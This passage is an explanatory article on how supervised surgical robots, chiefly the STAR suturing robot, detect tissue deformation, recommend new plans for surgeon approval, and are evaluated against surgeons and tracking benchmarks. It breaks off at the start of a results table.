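# When a surgical robot asks for a new plan: tissue deformation, surgeon approval and safety

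## Surgical robots that act under a surgeon's supervision

A surgical robot is a computer-controlled machine that holds, positions or moves a surgical instrument. Surgeons first used one in 1985, to take brain biopsies. Robots are now common in many hospitals. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the share of general surgery done with robots rose from 1.8% in 2012 to 15.1% in 2018. Almost all of these machines move only when a surgeon moves them. A few carry out part of an operation by themselves while a surgeon watches, but these are still largely experimental on soft organs.

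Soft organs such as the bowel and liver are difficult for a robot to operate on by itself because they can move and change shape after the cuts or stitches have been planned. One remedy is to have the robot measure the change, pause when the change exceeds a set limit, and ask the surgeon to approve a new plan. How well this protects the patient depends on how well the robot measures the change, where the designers set the limit, and whether the surgeon would notice if the new plan were wrong.

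### Teleoperation and supervisory control

The most widely used surgical robot, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, is teleoperated by a surgeon who sits at a console away from the operating table, looks at a magnified three-dimensional image and moves a pair of hand controls. Robotic arms at the table reproduce those movements with small wristed instruments, and software filters out hand tremor (Kuzmych, Lococo and colleagues, *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, 2026). The machine cannot act without the operator's input (*Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*, a 2024 review). The surgeon keeps the plan in mind and changes it while watching, so if the bowel slides a few millimetres, the surgeon sees it and reaches a few millimetres further.

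Under supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. A robot that sews under supervision first captures images of the tissue. Its software computes where each stitch should go, the surgeon accepts or changes that plan, and the motors then carry it out. *Supervised Autonomous In Vivo Robotic Surgery on Soft Tissues is Feasible*, a 2016 statement from Children's National, the hospital that developed one such robot, describes the surgeon as a supervisor whose hands are removed from the procedure.

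A surgeon supervising the robot makes a few decisions at particular moments and watches in between, rather than controlling it continuously. A teleoperating surgeon would correct for a slip of the bowel without thinking, but with a supervised robot, a sensor has to detect the slip or someone who is watching but not operating has to see it.

### Levels of autonomy

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy, prompted by the levels that already existed for road vehicles. Researchers still use the scale widely.

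| Level | Division of work | Example given by Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | A teleoperated robot, including one that scales the surgeon's movements down |
| 1, robot assistance | The human has continuous control and the robot guides or assists | Virtual fixtures, which are software limits on where an instrument can go |
| 2, task autonomy | The human starts a specific task and the robot performs it | The surgeon indicates where a running suture should go and the robot sews it |
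| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies and the human selects or approves one | A powered leg prosthesis that senses the wearer's desire to move and adjusts itself |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operating under an attending surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A robotic surgeon able to perform an entire operation, still science fiction in 2017 |

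Level 3 matters most here. The prostate biopsy robot iSR'obot Mona Lisa illustrates it better than the prosthesis, whose wearer never looks at a plan. The robot's software proposes needle targets for the particular patient, the urologist can change them, and the robot then positions the needle guide and the stopper that limits the needle's depth.

IEC/TR 60601-4-1, an international technical report on medical equipment, divides autonomy into four functions. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists them as generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. At Level 3, the robot generates the options and executes the one the surgeon selects, and both can monitor.

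The surgeon's selection of a strategy may take considerable judgment or very little. Yang and colleagues' definition covers both a surgeon who chooses among several strategies and one who approves a single strategy that the software has picked. A surgeon has to compare strategies to choose among them, but can approve one with a single tap on a screen that doesn't show the discarded alternatives. Yang and colleagues add that a Level 3 surgical robot can perform its task without close oversight, which makes the approval even more important.

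Papers disagree on autonomy levels. Yang and colleagues place the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), a suturing robot from 2016, at Level 2, while *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) places it at Level 3. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, rates robotic bone milling as Level 4, one level above its rating in the main review of cleared devices. The need for a surgeon's approval does not settle the level either. In the version of the scale that the device review uses, a Level 4 robot, like a Level 3 robot, waits for a surgeon to approve its plan. It makes minor updates by itself and may request help when extreme changes push its uncertainty past safe limits. A robot that asks for a new plan because tissue has moved could therefore count as Level 3 or Level 4. Describing who generates, selects, executes and monitors at each step is more informative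 than giving a level number.

### What regulators have cleared, and what has reached patients

For their device review, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) screened 37,981 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records, last searched in December 2023, and identified 49 distinct surgical robots. Of these, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none at Level 4 or 5. The 42 include the da Vinci and its competitors because Lee and colleagues counted teleoperated robots as Level 1, whereas Yang and colleagues would put them at Level 0. A single researcher did the screening and worked partly from manufacturers' websites, so borderline cases warrant some caution.

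None of the seven robots at Levels 2 and 3 sews. At Level 2, the Senhance steers its camera automatically, the CorPath GRX makes preset movements with catheters and wires, the TMINI is a handheld bone tool that compensates for the surgeon's hand movement, and the AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a waterjet once the treatment map is complete. The Level 3 robots are the Mona Lisa, the TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee replacements, and the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles. All three had clinical test data, compared with only 19 of the 49 robots in the whole set.

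Lee and colleagues also observe that current Level 2 and Level 3 robots keep risk down by requiring the surgeon to review and decide what the robot will do. The surgeon's approval is so already part of the safety case for robots on the market, but Lee and colleagues doubt that it will be enough for more autonomous ones.

The FDA has cleared more robots since then. Kuzmych and colleagues date the approval of the da Vinci 5, which adds force feedback, to 2024, and *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems* (Alexander, 2025) reports clearances for Medtronic's Hugo and a robot from CMR Surgical. All three are console-operated, so they would rank at the bottom of the autonomy scale. The da Vinci 5 would not add to the total, because Lee and colleagues counted successive generations of a robot as one. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a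 systematic review from August 2026, still uses the count of 49, so the figures for Levels 2 and 3 may be out of date and uncorrected.

No published study appears to describe a robot autonomously suturing soft tissue in a human patient. Children's National reported suturing on pig tissue and in living pigs. The August 2026 review found that almost all work on artificial intelligence during robotic operations was preclinical, with a few experiments in live pigs. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (May 2026) listed only work on pig bowel and pig gallbladders under autonomous surgery.

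Two reviews could mislead readers into thinking that autonomous suturing has reached the clinic. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues state in their abstract that some autonomous systems are in clinical use, then list intestinal anastomosis, the surgical joining of two ends of bowel, among procedures that show what such systems can now do. The body of their paper shows that the suturing results came only from artificial models and tissue outside the body. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, from January 2026, describes cleared Level 3 systems as capable of suturing, but the device list by Lee and colleagues contradicts this.

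The claim holds only for suturing. The AquaBeam cuts soft tissue in patients, and lasers reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence once the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye. Both machines remove tissue according to a map, whereas a suturing robot must grip, pierce and pull tissue that is free to move.

### Why bone can be planned in advance and bowel cannot

Bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation. For a joint replacement, software uses a scan to work out which bone to remove, and the surgeon checks the result. The team then performs registration, finding the transformation that maps the plan onto the patient's tissue in its current position. For a rigid object, that transformation needs six numbers, three for shift and three for rotation. If the leg moves on the table, every point of the thigh bone moves with it in the same way, so the team can realign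 the whole plan by finding six new numbers. The TSolution One can work this way even though, as Rivero-Moreno and colleagues note, it cannot tell one kind of tissue from another and only executes its scheduled cuts. Some dental robots drill the jaw from a preoperative plan in much the same way.

Two points a centimetre apart on a loop of bowel can move in different directions, and the tissue between them can stretch or fold, so a short list of numbers cannot describe the loop. Several causes deform it at once, each on its own timescale.

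With each breath, the diaphragm pushes the abdominal organs down and then lets them return. This motion is fairly regular, especially in a patient on a ventilator, so a robot can in principle wait for the same moment in each breath. Gravity moves the bowel more abruptly. The bowel hangs from the mesentery, a fold of tissue that carries its blood vessels, and slides to a new position when the team tilts the table or lifts a neighbouring organ. The bowel also swells slowly as it takes up fluid after surgeons handle it, so its wall may be thicker by the end of an operation.

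The pull of instruments and sutures is the most awkward cause of tissue deformation because the robot produces it by carrying out the plan, so a better scan before the operation would not prevent it. A grasper stretches the edge it holds, and a tightened stitch gathers the tissue around it and shifts the site of the next stitch. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has 20 stitches spaced 3 millimetres apart and that each tightened stitch pulls the remaining sites 0.2 millimetres along the edge. After ten stitches, the next site is 2 millimetres from its planned position, two thirds of the stitch spacing, even though every movement was accurate.

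Surgeons constantly make small adjustments as soft tissue changes shape. In Compliance's *Supervised Autonomous Robot Performs Soft Tissue Surgery* cites these adjustments in explaining why soft-tissue surgery remained manual after robots had begun to operate on bone. A robot that sews bowel needs some substitute for them. It can correct its plan by itself or involve the surgeon.

### Checkpoint, trigger, alarm, stop and takeover

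A surgeon and a surgical robot can interrupt each other in several ways, which descriptions of these robots often fail to distinguish. An imaginary operation can show the differences. A robot is to join two ends of bowel with 20 stitches, and its software has computed a position for each.

Before the first stitch, the screen shows the 20 stitch positions, and the robot stays locked until the surgeon approves them. This is a checkpoint, a planned point where the robot may not continue until a person approves the next step. It occurs in every operation, even when nothing has gone wrong. Yang, Kang and colleagues propose the same arrangement for future catheter robots, whose software would break a procedure into subtasks and submit a plan for each to the clinician for approval.

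After the surgeon approves the plan, the robot sews eight stitches. The camera then measures that the tissue around the ninth site has moved 4 millimetres since the plan was made. The designers have set the deformation threshold, the amount of measured change above which the plan no longer counts as valid, at 3 millimetres. The replanning trigger is the rule that compares the two figures and rejects the current plan. What happens next is a separate design choice. The software could compute a new plan and continue sewing, but in the designs discussed here it displays a replanning prompt, a message that the trigger has fired and the surgeon's decision is needed, and the robot waits at a new checkpoint. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues describe STAR as working this way. This kind of trigger needs an explicit plan to compare the tissue with, and some robots trained on demonstrations have none.

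An alarm alerts the surgeon but doesn't pause the robot or change its plan. For example, if the thread tension nears its permitted maximum at the twelfth stitch, a tone sounds, but the robot goes on to the thirteenth even if the surgeon is looking elsewhere. At a checkpoint, by contrast, the robot waits until the surgeon responds.

If a fold of tissue covers the camera's view at the fifteenth stitch, the robot's motors stop automatically. The stop doesn't require anyone's consent, and it doesn't produce a new plan. Yang, Kang and colleagues want a similar safeguard for remotely supervised catheter robots, which would pause when the system detected a fault. Stopping may leave a needle halfway through the bowel wall, so designers also have to decide what the robot should do with the tissue it is holding.

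The surgeon now sees blood coming from the mesentery, which no sensor on the robot measures. The surgeon switches the robot out of automatic mode, controls the bleeding and finishes the last stitches by hand. This is a takeover, in which a person resumes direct control of the task. The robot may request a takeover, or the surgeon may start one unprompted, as here. It works only if someone at the table has the skill and the instruments to continue from a half-finished join. For this reason, Yang, Kang and colleagues want local staff trained in how and when to intervene, and *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, calls for every automated function to have a declared handover plan and a statement of who may override it.

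## How one suturing robot asks for a new plan

The 3-millimetre limit in the imaginary operation comes from the suturing robot STAR, which checks after each stitch whether the bowel has moved too far to keep using the same plan. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) describe a laparoscopic version, which operates through small openings in the abdomen, in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*. They tested it on artificial bowel and then in four living pigs.

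### From scan to stitch

STAR has two robotic arms. One carries a motorised suturing tool that drives a curved needle around a fixed circular path, through whatever tissue lies in its jaw, and the other carries the cameras. A near-infrared camera follows fluorescent markers that the team attaches to the corners of the cut bowel, and a second camera measures the surface's shape from striped light projected onto it. The markers are necessary because soft tissue has few distinctive features. Methods that rely on the tissue's own surface struggle with such uniform scenes, according to *A Biocompatible Near-Infrared 3D Tracking System*.

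Before the robot started suturing in the pigs, a surgeon cut through a loop of small bowel, and the team brought the open ends together and hung them from the abdominal wall with stay sutures, which are threads that hold tissue in position. The bowel had to hang in a limited region that suited both the cameras and the arm. De Momi and Segato count this among the study's limitations in their commentary, *Autonomous robotic surgery makes light work of anastomosis*.

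The person at the screen, whom Saeidi and colleagues call the operator, then works through a loop with the robot:

1. The operator starts a planning round, and the software follows the markers until the tissue comes to rest between breaths.
2. The cameras scan the bowel while it is still, because movement would blur the three-dimensional measurement.
3. The software proposes two suture plans. Both space the stitches 3 mm apart between the markers, and one adds stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent.
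4. The operator chooses a plan.
5. The camera backs away by 4 cm to make room for the tool. At the next pause in breathing, it records where the markers lie. The robot places one stitch, waits while a human assistant clears the loose thread, and pulls the thread tight.
6. At another pause, the camera records the markers again, and the software compares their positions with the first snapshot.
7. The screen shows either a recommendation to make a new plan or a message that the current plan is still usable.

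The operator's choice in step 4 is narrow because both plans come from the same scan and markers. A misplaced marker or a distorted scan would affect both plans, so comparing them would not reveal the fault.

Before the operator sees a plan, the software discards any that are too noisy and simulates the tool at every stitch position to predict collisions. For each position, it counts the scanned points that would hit the tool and the points that would fit properly inside the jaw. If the number of points hitting the tool exceeds 80% of the number fitting inside the jaw, the software warns the operator that the stitch may go wrong, and the operator can ask for another plan.

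The system does not detect missed stitches automatically. The operator has to notice that the needle has caught only one layer of bowel or entered at the wrong place, then shift the tool slightly and repeat the stitch. Saeidi and colleagues planned to add a sensor that would confirm both layers were in the jaw before the needle fired.

### The 3 mm rule

The replanning trigger is simple enough to write in one line. Let *x*₀ be a marker's position in the first snapshot and *x*ₖ its position after stitch number *k*. The software recommends a new plan if, for any marker,

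‖*x*ₖ − *x*₀‖ > 3 mm

where the double bars mean the straight-line distance between the two positions. Saeidi and colleagues justify the figure by the size of the tool. A movement greater than 3 mm exceeds more than half the tool jaw, so stitches placed by the old plan would land in the wrong position. This reason concerns the instrument, and whether 3 mm is also a good limit for the patient is a separate question.

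STAR's rule can catch slow drift because it compares each snapshot with the first one, not the previous one. Suppose each stitch pulls a marker 0.5 mm in the same direction. A rule that compared consecutive snapshots would measure only 0.5 mm each time and never fire. STAR's rule would measure the total shift and fire after the seventh stitch, at 3.5 mm.

The rule can also miss tissue movement or detect it late. It uses three markers for the back wall of the bowel and two for the front wall, so the edge between two markers could bulge while the markers stayed in place. It checks only between stitches, so tissue that slips as the needle approaches will not trigger the rule until the stitch is in.

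It is not entirely clear whether STAR requires a new plan or only recommends one. In the 2022 paper, the robot "suggests" a new plan to the operator, who might be free to dismiss the suggestion and continue with the old one. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery*, an earlier version of the study that Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues posted in 2021, has a flow chart with a true checkpoint, where the system notifies the operator and switches back to measuring for another round of planning.

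### Sewing between breaths

If the software measured the tissue at random moments, breathing would constantly trigger requests for a new plan. STAR therefore measures and sews only in the short pause at the end of each breath, which it must detect reliably.

Saeidi and colleagues trained a neural network to label the markers as moving or stopped, based on their positions and direction of movement over the previous two seconds. They trained it on 9,294 labelled examples from operations on pigs. In a test on artificial bowel, they varied the distance and orientation of the markers and counted a mistake whenever the network mislabelled the start or end of a pause. The network was right in 91.52% of 165 breathing cycles in that test, and in 90.00% of 60 samples from four living pigs. The paper reports that the network beat two simpler methods based on changes between video frames, but it mixes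 up the labels of those two methods, so their individual scores are unreliable.

The robot also has to arrive at the right moment. If *T* is the length of a breath, *d* the distance to the stitch and *v* the tool's average speed, the robot starts moving at

*t* = *nT* − *d*/*v*

where *n* is the smallest whole number of breaths that puts the starting time in the future. At 14 breaths a minute, *T* is about 4.3 seconds. Suppose the tool has 20 mm to travel at 4 mm per second, which takes 5 seconds. It cannot arrive by the end of the first breath, so it aims for the end of the second, at 8.6 seconds, and sets off at 3.6 seconds. The tissue is then inside the jaw, and the needle fires at the following pause.

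The pause lasts 1.143 seconds and the needle takes 0.5 seconds to pass through the tissue, which leaves about 0.64 seconds to spare. The network that labels tissue as moving or still is wrong nearly one time in ten. Labeling moving tissue as still is the more serious mistake, because the scan blurs or the needle enters tissue that is sliding past. If the network labels still tissue as moving, the robot loses about four seconds waiting for another breath. The published accuracy combines both kinds of mistake.

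### The phantom trial

For the main comparison, Saeidi and colleagues used phantoms, which are artificial copies of bowel tissue. STAR completed five joins, and four surgeons completed eight in total, four by ordinary laparoscopy and four with a teleoperated da Vinci. A moving platform imitated breathing with an amplitude of 3 mm. The researchers also deformed each phantom three times, once during suturing of the back wall and twice during suturing of the front wall, by loosening the stay sutures and tightening them in a different direction.

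| | STAR, phantom | Laparoscopy, phantom | Teleoperation, phantom | STAR, pigs | Laparoscopy, pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Stitches | 118 | 111 | 139 | 86 | 21 |
| Corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Average time (minutes) | 55.41 | 51.08 | 31.96 | 62.03 | 25.6 |

STAR placed 83.05% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. The operator made 20 corrections, 12 of them at the corners, moving the tool by 3.1 mm on average. STAR's stitches were more evenly spaced than the surgeons'. The standard deviation of the spacing was 26% of the average for STAR, 41% for teleoperation and 45% for laparoscopy.

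The correction rates in the table are hard to compare because they measure different things. Saeidi and colleagues counted the operator's adjustments to the needle's position for STAR, but for the surgeons they counted each time a needle went into the tissue and came straight out again. A surgeon may hesitate to get a better stitch, but this counts as a correction just as a miss by the robot does.

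STAR needed corrections because of small planning errors, inaccurate tool positioning, corners that were hard to reach, and bites that were too shallow. The 3 mm rule guards only against tissue movement after the plan is made, so it does not catch a plan that was wrong from the start if the markers have not moved.

STAR took 55.41 minutes to place 24 stitches per join, while teleoperating surgeons placed about 35 in 31.96 minutes, on average. Saeidi and colleagues attribute 19.66 minutes per join to replanning and supervision together, which would account for most of the difference in time. Cautious speed limits on the arm also contributed.

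Removing the checkpoint would not eliminate all 19.66 minutes of supervision, because somebody would still need to correct the robot's bad stitches. The paper defines supervision in one passage as adjusting the robot after a bad stitch, and in another it includes approving plans.

More seriously, the researchers measured the finished joins but did not report how often the 3 mm rule triggered a recommendation to replan. They deformed the five robot-sewn phantoms 15 times in all. If they had reported how many of those deformations led to a recommendation, and how many recommendations came at other times, their trial would have provided a first estimate of missed deformations and false prompts.

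### The pig trial

Saeidi and colleagues then used STAR to join the small bowel of four living pigs and had a surgeon do the same operation laparoscopically on a fifth. All four pigs treated with STAR survived until the researchers examined the joins a week later.

STAR placed 66.28% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, well below its rate on phantoms. The operator had to adjust 29 of the 86 stitches, by 3.85 mm on average and by as much as 8.15 mm. Saeidi and colleagues list several reasons for the lower rate, all from conditions that phantoms do not reproduce. The animals differed in size, which affected the tool's reach. The stay sutures pulled on flexible skin and added movement, gas leaked from the abdomen, and swollen bowel sometimes did not fit in the jaw. The surgeon in the control operation placed 57.14% of stitches correctly at the first attempt, but one operation with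 21 stitches is too little data to rank the two.

Operations with STAR took 62.03 minutes on average, including 8.5 minutes of planning and 10.2 minutes of supervision. The control operation took 25.6 minutes. The planning time covers three plans, so each took nearly three minutes. STAR plans the back and front walls separately, which suggests that two of the three were first plans and only about one per animal replaced an earlier plan. There may therefore have been only about four replacements across the four animals.

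The pig trial used a different workflow from the phantom trial. To protect the animals, Saeidi and colleagues had the operator fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch and added operator approval for each firing of the needle. They also offered fewer plan options and reduced the number of replanning steps, which left the operator fewer decisions to make after the tissue moved. The 66.28% therefore comes from a robot whose operator approved every stitch, and it does not show how the phantom workflow would have performed in a living animal.

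After a week, healing and inflammation in STAR's joins looked similar to the control, and the bowel was about as open. The researchers also pressurised each join until it leaked, stopping at 1.2 pounds per square inch (psi) to preserve the tissue for microscopy. The control and two of STAR's joins reached that limit, but the other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12 psi. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons at making a leak-free join. That is generous, because half of its joins held less than a fifth of the pressure that the control withstood. In Robohub's *Interview with Axel Krieger and Justin Opfermann* (2022), two of the researchers also describe the joins as similar in strength to manually sewn ones.

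Neither trial compared STAR with and without the checkpoint. Saeidi and colleagues compared the whole robot with surgeons, so STAR's even spacing could be due as much to its motorised needle, measured stitch positions and timing between breaths as to the operator's approval of new plans. In a direct comparison, researchers would deform the tissue in the same way for two versions of the robot, one that asked for a new plan and one that kept to the old plan. A third version that replanned without asking would separate the value of a new plan from that of the operator's approval.

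### How much help the robot had

In the robot's operation on a pig, people prepared the bowel by hand, and during the sewing the operator approved each needle firing and corrected about a third of the stitches. The robot's task took about one hour of the roughly four-hour procedure. The Independent's *Robot performs surgery without help from humans* wrongly reported that the robot had no human assistance. *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery*, from the American engineering society ASME, more accurately described the same experiment as surgery with human supervision.

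Medical reviews have made similar mistakes. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* calls the 2022 system capable of fully automated bowel joining. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues write that STAR performs the procedure independently once a human approves the plan. They leave out the operator's corrections, which were necessary even on phantoms. A reader who relied on their description would conclude that approving a good plan is enough, but the operator also had to watch how the robot carried it out.

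### The 2016 version

In STAR's first operations on living pigs, in 2016, the operator supervised the robot much more closely, monitoring each sub-step as it placed the stitches. This was open surgery, with the bowel held steady outside the body, so the robot did not have to deal with breathing. It produced a single plan, a straight line of stitches. According to Saeidi and colleagues, it had no way to suggest changing the plan.

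The researchers described the 2016 robot in more ambitious terms at the time. In Children's National's *Supervised autonomous robotic surgery is feasible and outperforms standard surgery techniques*, technical lead Axel Krieger says that the robot could detect arbitrary tissue motion in real time and adjust automatically. Strickland's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* also reports that it adjusted its plan as tissue moved. This description and the more modest one may both be right if the robot shifted its stitch positions to follow the markers but never checked whether the plan as a whole still fit. If so, the later robot added a request to the operator, whereas the earlier one made its corrections without notifying the operator.

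In 2016, the robot completed 57.8% of its stitches without adjustment. News reports gave similar figures, but not for stitches. Strickland wrote that researchers intervened in about 40% of trials, while PBS's *New robot surgeon sews up pig intestines* reported that the robot operated autonomously for 60% of the experiment. PBS also quotes surgeon Peter Kim, who compared the team to parents watching a child about to walk. He insisted that the robot could have managed alone, which may be true, but the experiment did not test it.

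Saeidi and colleagues present the rise from 57.8% to 83% as evidence of greater autonomy, but the later robot reached 83% in phantoms and 66.28% in living pigs. It also operated laparoscopically, which is harder than sewing bowel that someone has fixed in place outside the body. The improvement is probably real, but we can't tell from these figures how much of it came from the replanning loop.

The quality of the 2016 joins attracted more attention than the supervision. The original paper, *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016), claimed that STAR achieved better outcomes than expert surgeons in both pig tissue and living pigs. Scientific American's *Robot Surgeon Successfully Sews Pig Intestine* reported that bowel sewn by STAR withstood nearly twice as much pressure before leaking as bowel sewn by hand. However, Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue'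 surgery* (2016) quotes the researchers as finding no significant difference between techniques in how often the needle went in at the wrong place.

Blake Hannaford, a surgical roboticist at the University of Washington who was not involved, told Strickland that such robots would not reach the operating room soon. He pointed out that people had to place the markers. He also said that surgeons often join bowel with a stapler in seconds, so the task did not justify such elaborate equipment. The team replied that the task was a proof of concept. Hannaford's objections still apply to the 2022 robot, which needed markers and took about an hour.

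### Work since 2022

After the pig trial, Krieger and Opfermann told Robohub that they were working on tracking without markers, planned to add fail-safes and hoped to begin studies in patients within a few years. ASME reported that the robot needed to be faster and still lacked a way to detect its own errors and redo the work. In 2026, Kuzmych and colleagues still named the trial in four pigs as the most advanced preclinical example of autonomous surgical assistance.

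Other groups have tried to automate suturing with more ordinary instruments. *STITCH* (2024) describes one such attempt with unmodified needles and thread, and calls the complete suturing task an open problem. Researchers have automated individual steps such as picking up the needle, passing it between grippers and tying a knot, often with success rates around 90%, but errors accumulate over a sequence. If five steps each succeed 90% of the time and fail independently, the whole sequence succeeds only 59% of the time. STAR's special tool avoids several of these steps by driving the needle mechanically.

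Krieger's group has since built a robot for blood vessels, called µSTAR. Haworth, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic System with Optical Coherence Tomography Guidance for Vascular Anastomosis*, explain that STAR's approach does not suit vessels because it makes one plan and updates it only when the tissue has moved by millimetres, whereas a small vessel may be only a millimetre wide. µSTAR therefore measures the edge of the vessel again before each pass of the needle, however little the tissue has moved. It uses optical coherence tomography, which measures depth with reflected light.

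µSTAR still asks a person for a decision, but at a different point. A small camera photographs the site before and after the needle passes, and a neural network compares the pictures to decide whether the stitch has missed. If it has, the system asks the user whether to try again. This automates a check that STAR's operator had to make by eye.

The network classified 87.04% of 54 test pairs correctly. Successful stitches outnumbered missed ones by nearly three to one in the full set of pictures, so a detector that labelled every stitch successful would have scored close to 75% on a test set with the same mix. The sensor failed to find the vessel's edge correctly in about one scan in ten. The user has to position the tool by hand after three failed attempts, or when the system settles on a false edge.

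Haworth and colleagues tested µSTAR on pig arteries outside the body. It placed 90% of its stitches without human intervention, although a person pulled the thread through, cut it and tied the knots. Each stitch took 353 seconds, compared with an average of 141 seconds for three surgeons. In one artery, tension in the thread rotated the vessel on its holder, and the last stitch crossed over the first. µSTAR had measured the needle's distance from the edge before each pass, but this measurement did not show how far the vessel had turned.

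## Measuring tissue deformation and updating the plan

Every sensor that can follow soft tissue misses some kinds of movement, and movement that a sensor misses can't trigger replanning. µSTAR's scanner, for example, missed the turning of the artery. When a sensor does measure a change, registering the plan to the moved tissue adds further errors.

### Fluorescent markers and striped light

STAR's markers combine an adhesive with indocyanine green, a dye that glows under near-infrared light. Saeidi and colleagues used them because the camera can detect the glow through blood and thin layers of tissue, regardless of the white light in the abdomen. A single camera can measure only a marker's direction, so the software finds its position by extending a line from the camera through the marker's image until it meets the surface measured by the other camera. An error in the surface scan therefore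 also causes an error in the marker's calculated position.

A handful of markers gives no information about the tissue between them. Someone also has to attach each marker, and an instrument can block it from view. Saeidi and colleagues want to do without markers because approval to leave them in a patient is hard to get. When they examined the pigs a week after surgery, they found leftover markers encapsulated outside the join.

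Structured light measures the tissue surface between markers. A projector casts a known pattern of stripes, and a camera beside it records how the tissue's shape bends them. Because the projector and camera are in different places, software can triangulate the distance to each lit point. The result is a point cloud, a dense set of positions on the visible surface. The cloud doesn't record which piece of tissue each point lies on, so if the bowel slides sideways but its outline stays the same, the new cloud looks like the old one.

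STAR's scanner also cannot work while the robot is sewing, because the suturing tool would block its view. It measures from 5 to 8 cm away with the tool withdrawn. The stripes interfere with the operator's picture while they are on. The camera assembly is 3 cm wide and must enter through a soft gel port, which can press on the suturing tool and push it slightly out of position.

### Finding the corners without markers

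Saeidi and colleagues also trained a neural network to find the four corners of the cut bowel in a greyscale image, so that a later robot might plan without markers. The network's first stage separates bowel from background. Its second stage uses the image and that outline to produce a heat map, which is brightest where a corner is most likely to be. The software then keeps only the largest connected piece of bowel and discards any corners found outside it.

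The researchers moved a piece of artificial bowel in front of the camera for 45 seconds and took 50 evenly spaced frames from the video. They trained the network on the 25 odd-numbered frames and tested it on the 25 even-numbered frames. The average error was 2.3 pixels on the training frames and 2.6 on the test frames. In three test frames, the network found extra corners in the background, but the last step removed them.

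This was an easy test. Almost every test frame fell between two training frames less than a second away, and all of them showed the same phantom. The network can therefore fill in positions within one video, but the test gives little indication of how it would perform on a second specimen, let alone on bleeding bowel. Saeidi and colleagues compared the error with an allowable limit of 11.3 pixels, the average radius of the corners as they had outlined them. They gave neither figure in millimetres, so readers cannot compare the error with the 3 mm rule.

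The network was also designed for tissue that stays roughly where the team has placed it. Saeidi and colleagues expect the network would need a memory of earlier frames to handle rapid changes in position.

### Following points through endoscope video

The most attractive sensor is the stereo endoscope, because a da Vinci already has one. Its two lenses see the same point from slightly different positions. If *b* is the distance between the lenses, *f* the focal length in pixels and *x* − *x*′ the horizontal difference between the point's positions in the two aligned images, the point's depth is

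*z* = *bf* / (*x* − *x*′)

Stereo cameras are much less accurate at measuring movement towards or away from the lens than movement across the picture. Suppose that *b* is 5 mm, *f* is 1,000 pixels and the tissue is 80 mm away. The position of a point on the tissue then differs by 62.5 pixels between the two images. If the software makes a one-pixel matching error and measures 61.5 pixels, it calculates a depth of 81.3 mm, which is 1.3 mm too far. A one-pixel error sideways amounts to only 0.08 mm.

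Depth alone doesn't show where a piece of tissue has moved, so software has to recognise the same point from frame to frame. According to *STEP* (2026), this is hard because tissue deforms under a tool, reflections change its appearance and instruments hide the target. *SurgTAP-3D* (2026) lists much the same difficulties. *S3-Tracker* (2026) adds smoke and blood, and describes robust point tracking in surgery as unsolved.

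Public contests have measured how well the trackers perform. The first was held in 2022 and is described in *SurgT challenge* (Cartucho, Weld and colleagues, 2023). The organisers collected 157 stereo videos from 20 surgical cases and hid 20 of the videos for the final test. Annotators marked a recognisable point by hand in frame after frame. The organisers then imagined a sphere of 2.5 mm radius around the point and drew a box around the sphere's image. Each tracker had to keep its own box on the same patch of tissue, and its score was the average overlap between the two boxes, with 1 being perfect.

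The winner, which used a neural network to estimate how each pixel moves between images, scored 0.617. A conventional method called CSRT, which searches for the patch that best matches a stored template, scored 0.563 by itself, so learning had brought only a small gain by 2022. For scale, if two equal boxes each span 5 mm of tissue and one is shifted sideways by 1.2 mm, the area they share is about 0.61 of the total area they cover. The typical error may not have been 1.2 mm, because the average mixes close tracking with complete failures.

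SurgT was easier for trackers than an operation would be. The annotators needed points that they could recognise themselves, which favoured distinctive tissue. The organisers excluded frames from the ranking when the target was hidden or hard to label, which removed up to 20% of the frames in one test case. Two of the five test cases came from a pig cadaver, where only the camera moved.

The STIR contests, named after the dataset described in *Surgical Tattoos in Infrared* (2023), avoid the need for recognisable points. The researchers tattoo small dots of indocyanine green into tissue, photograph them in infrared, switch to white light while instruments move the tissue, and then photograph the dots in infrared again. The tracker receives only the white-light video, where the dots don't help it, and must predict where each dot ends up. The original dataset has more than 3,000 such movements.

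*Point Tracking in Surgery* (Schmidt, Karaoglu and colleagues, 2025) used 496 new points from live pigs and from tissue outside the body for the 2024 contest. The follow-up for the 2025 contest, also titled *Point Tracking in Surgery* (Schmidt, Karaoglu and colleagues, 2026), used another 234. Entrants could track points in the flat image or in three dimensions, and three-dimensional tracking matters more for a robot that has to reach the tissue. The 2025 organisers also ran a control program that assumed nothing had moved.

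| Share of points placed within | 2 mm | 4 mm | 8 mm | 16 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
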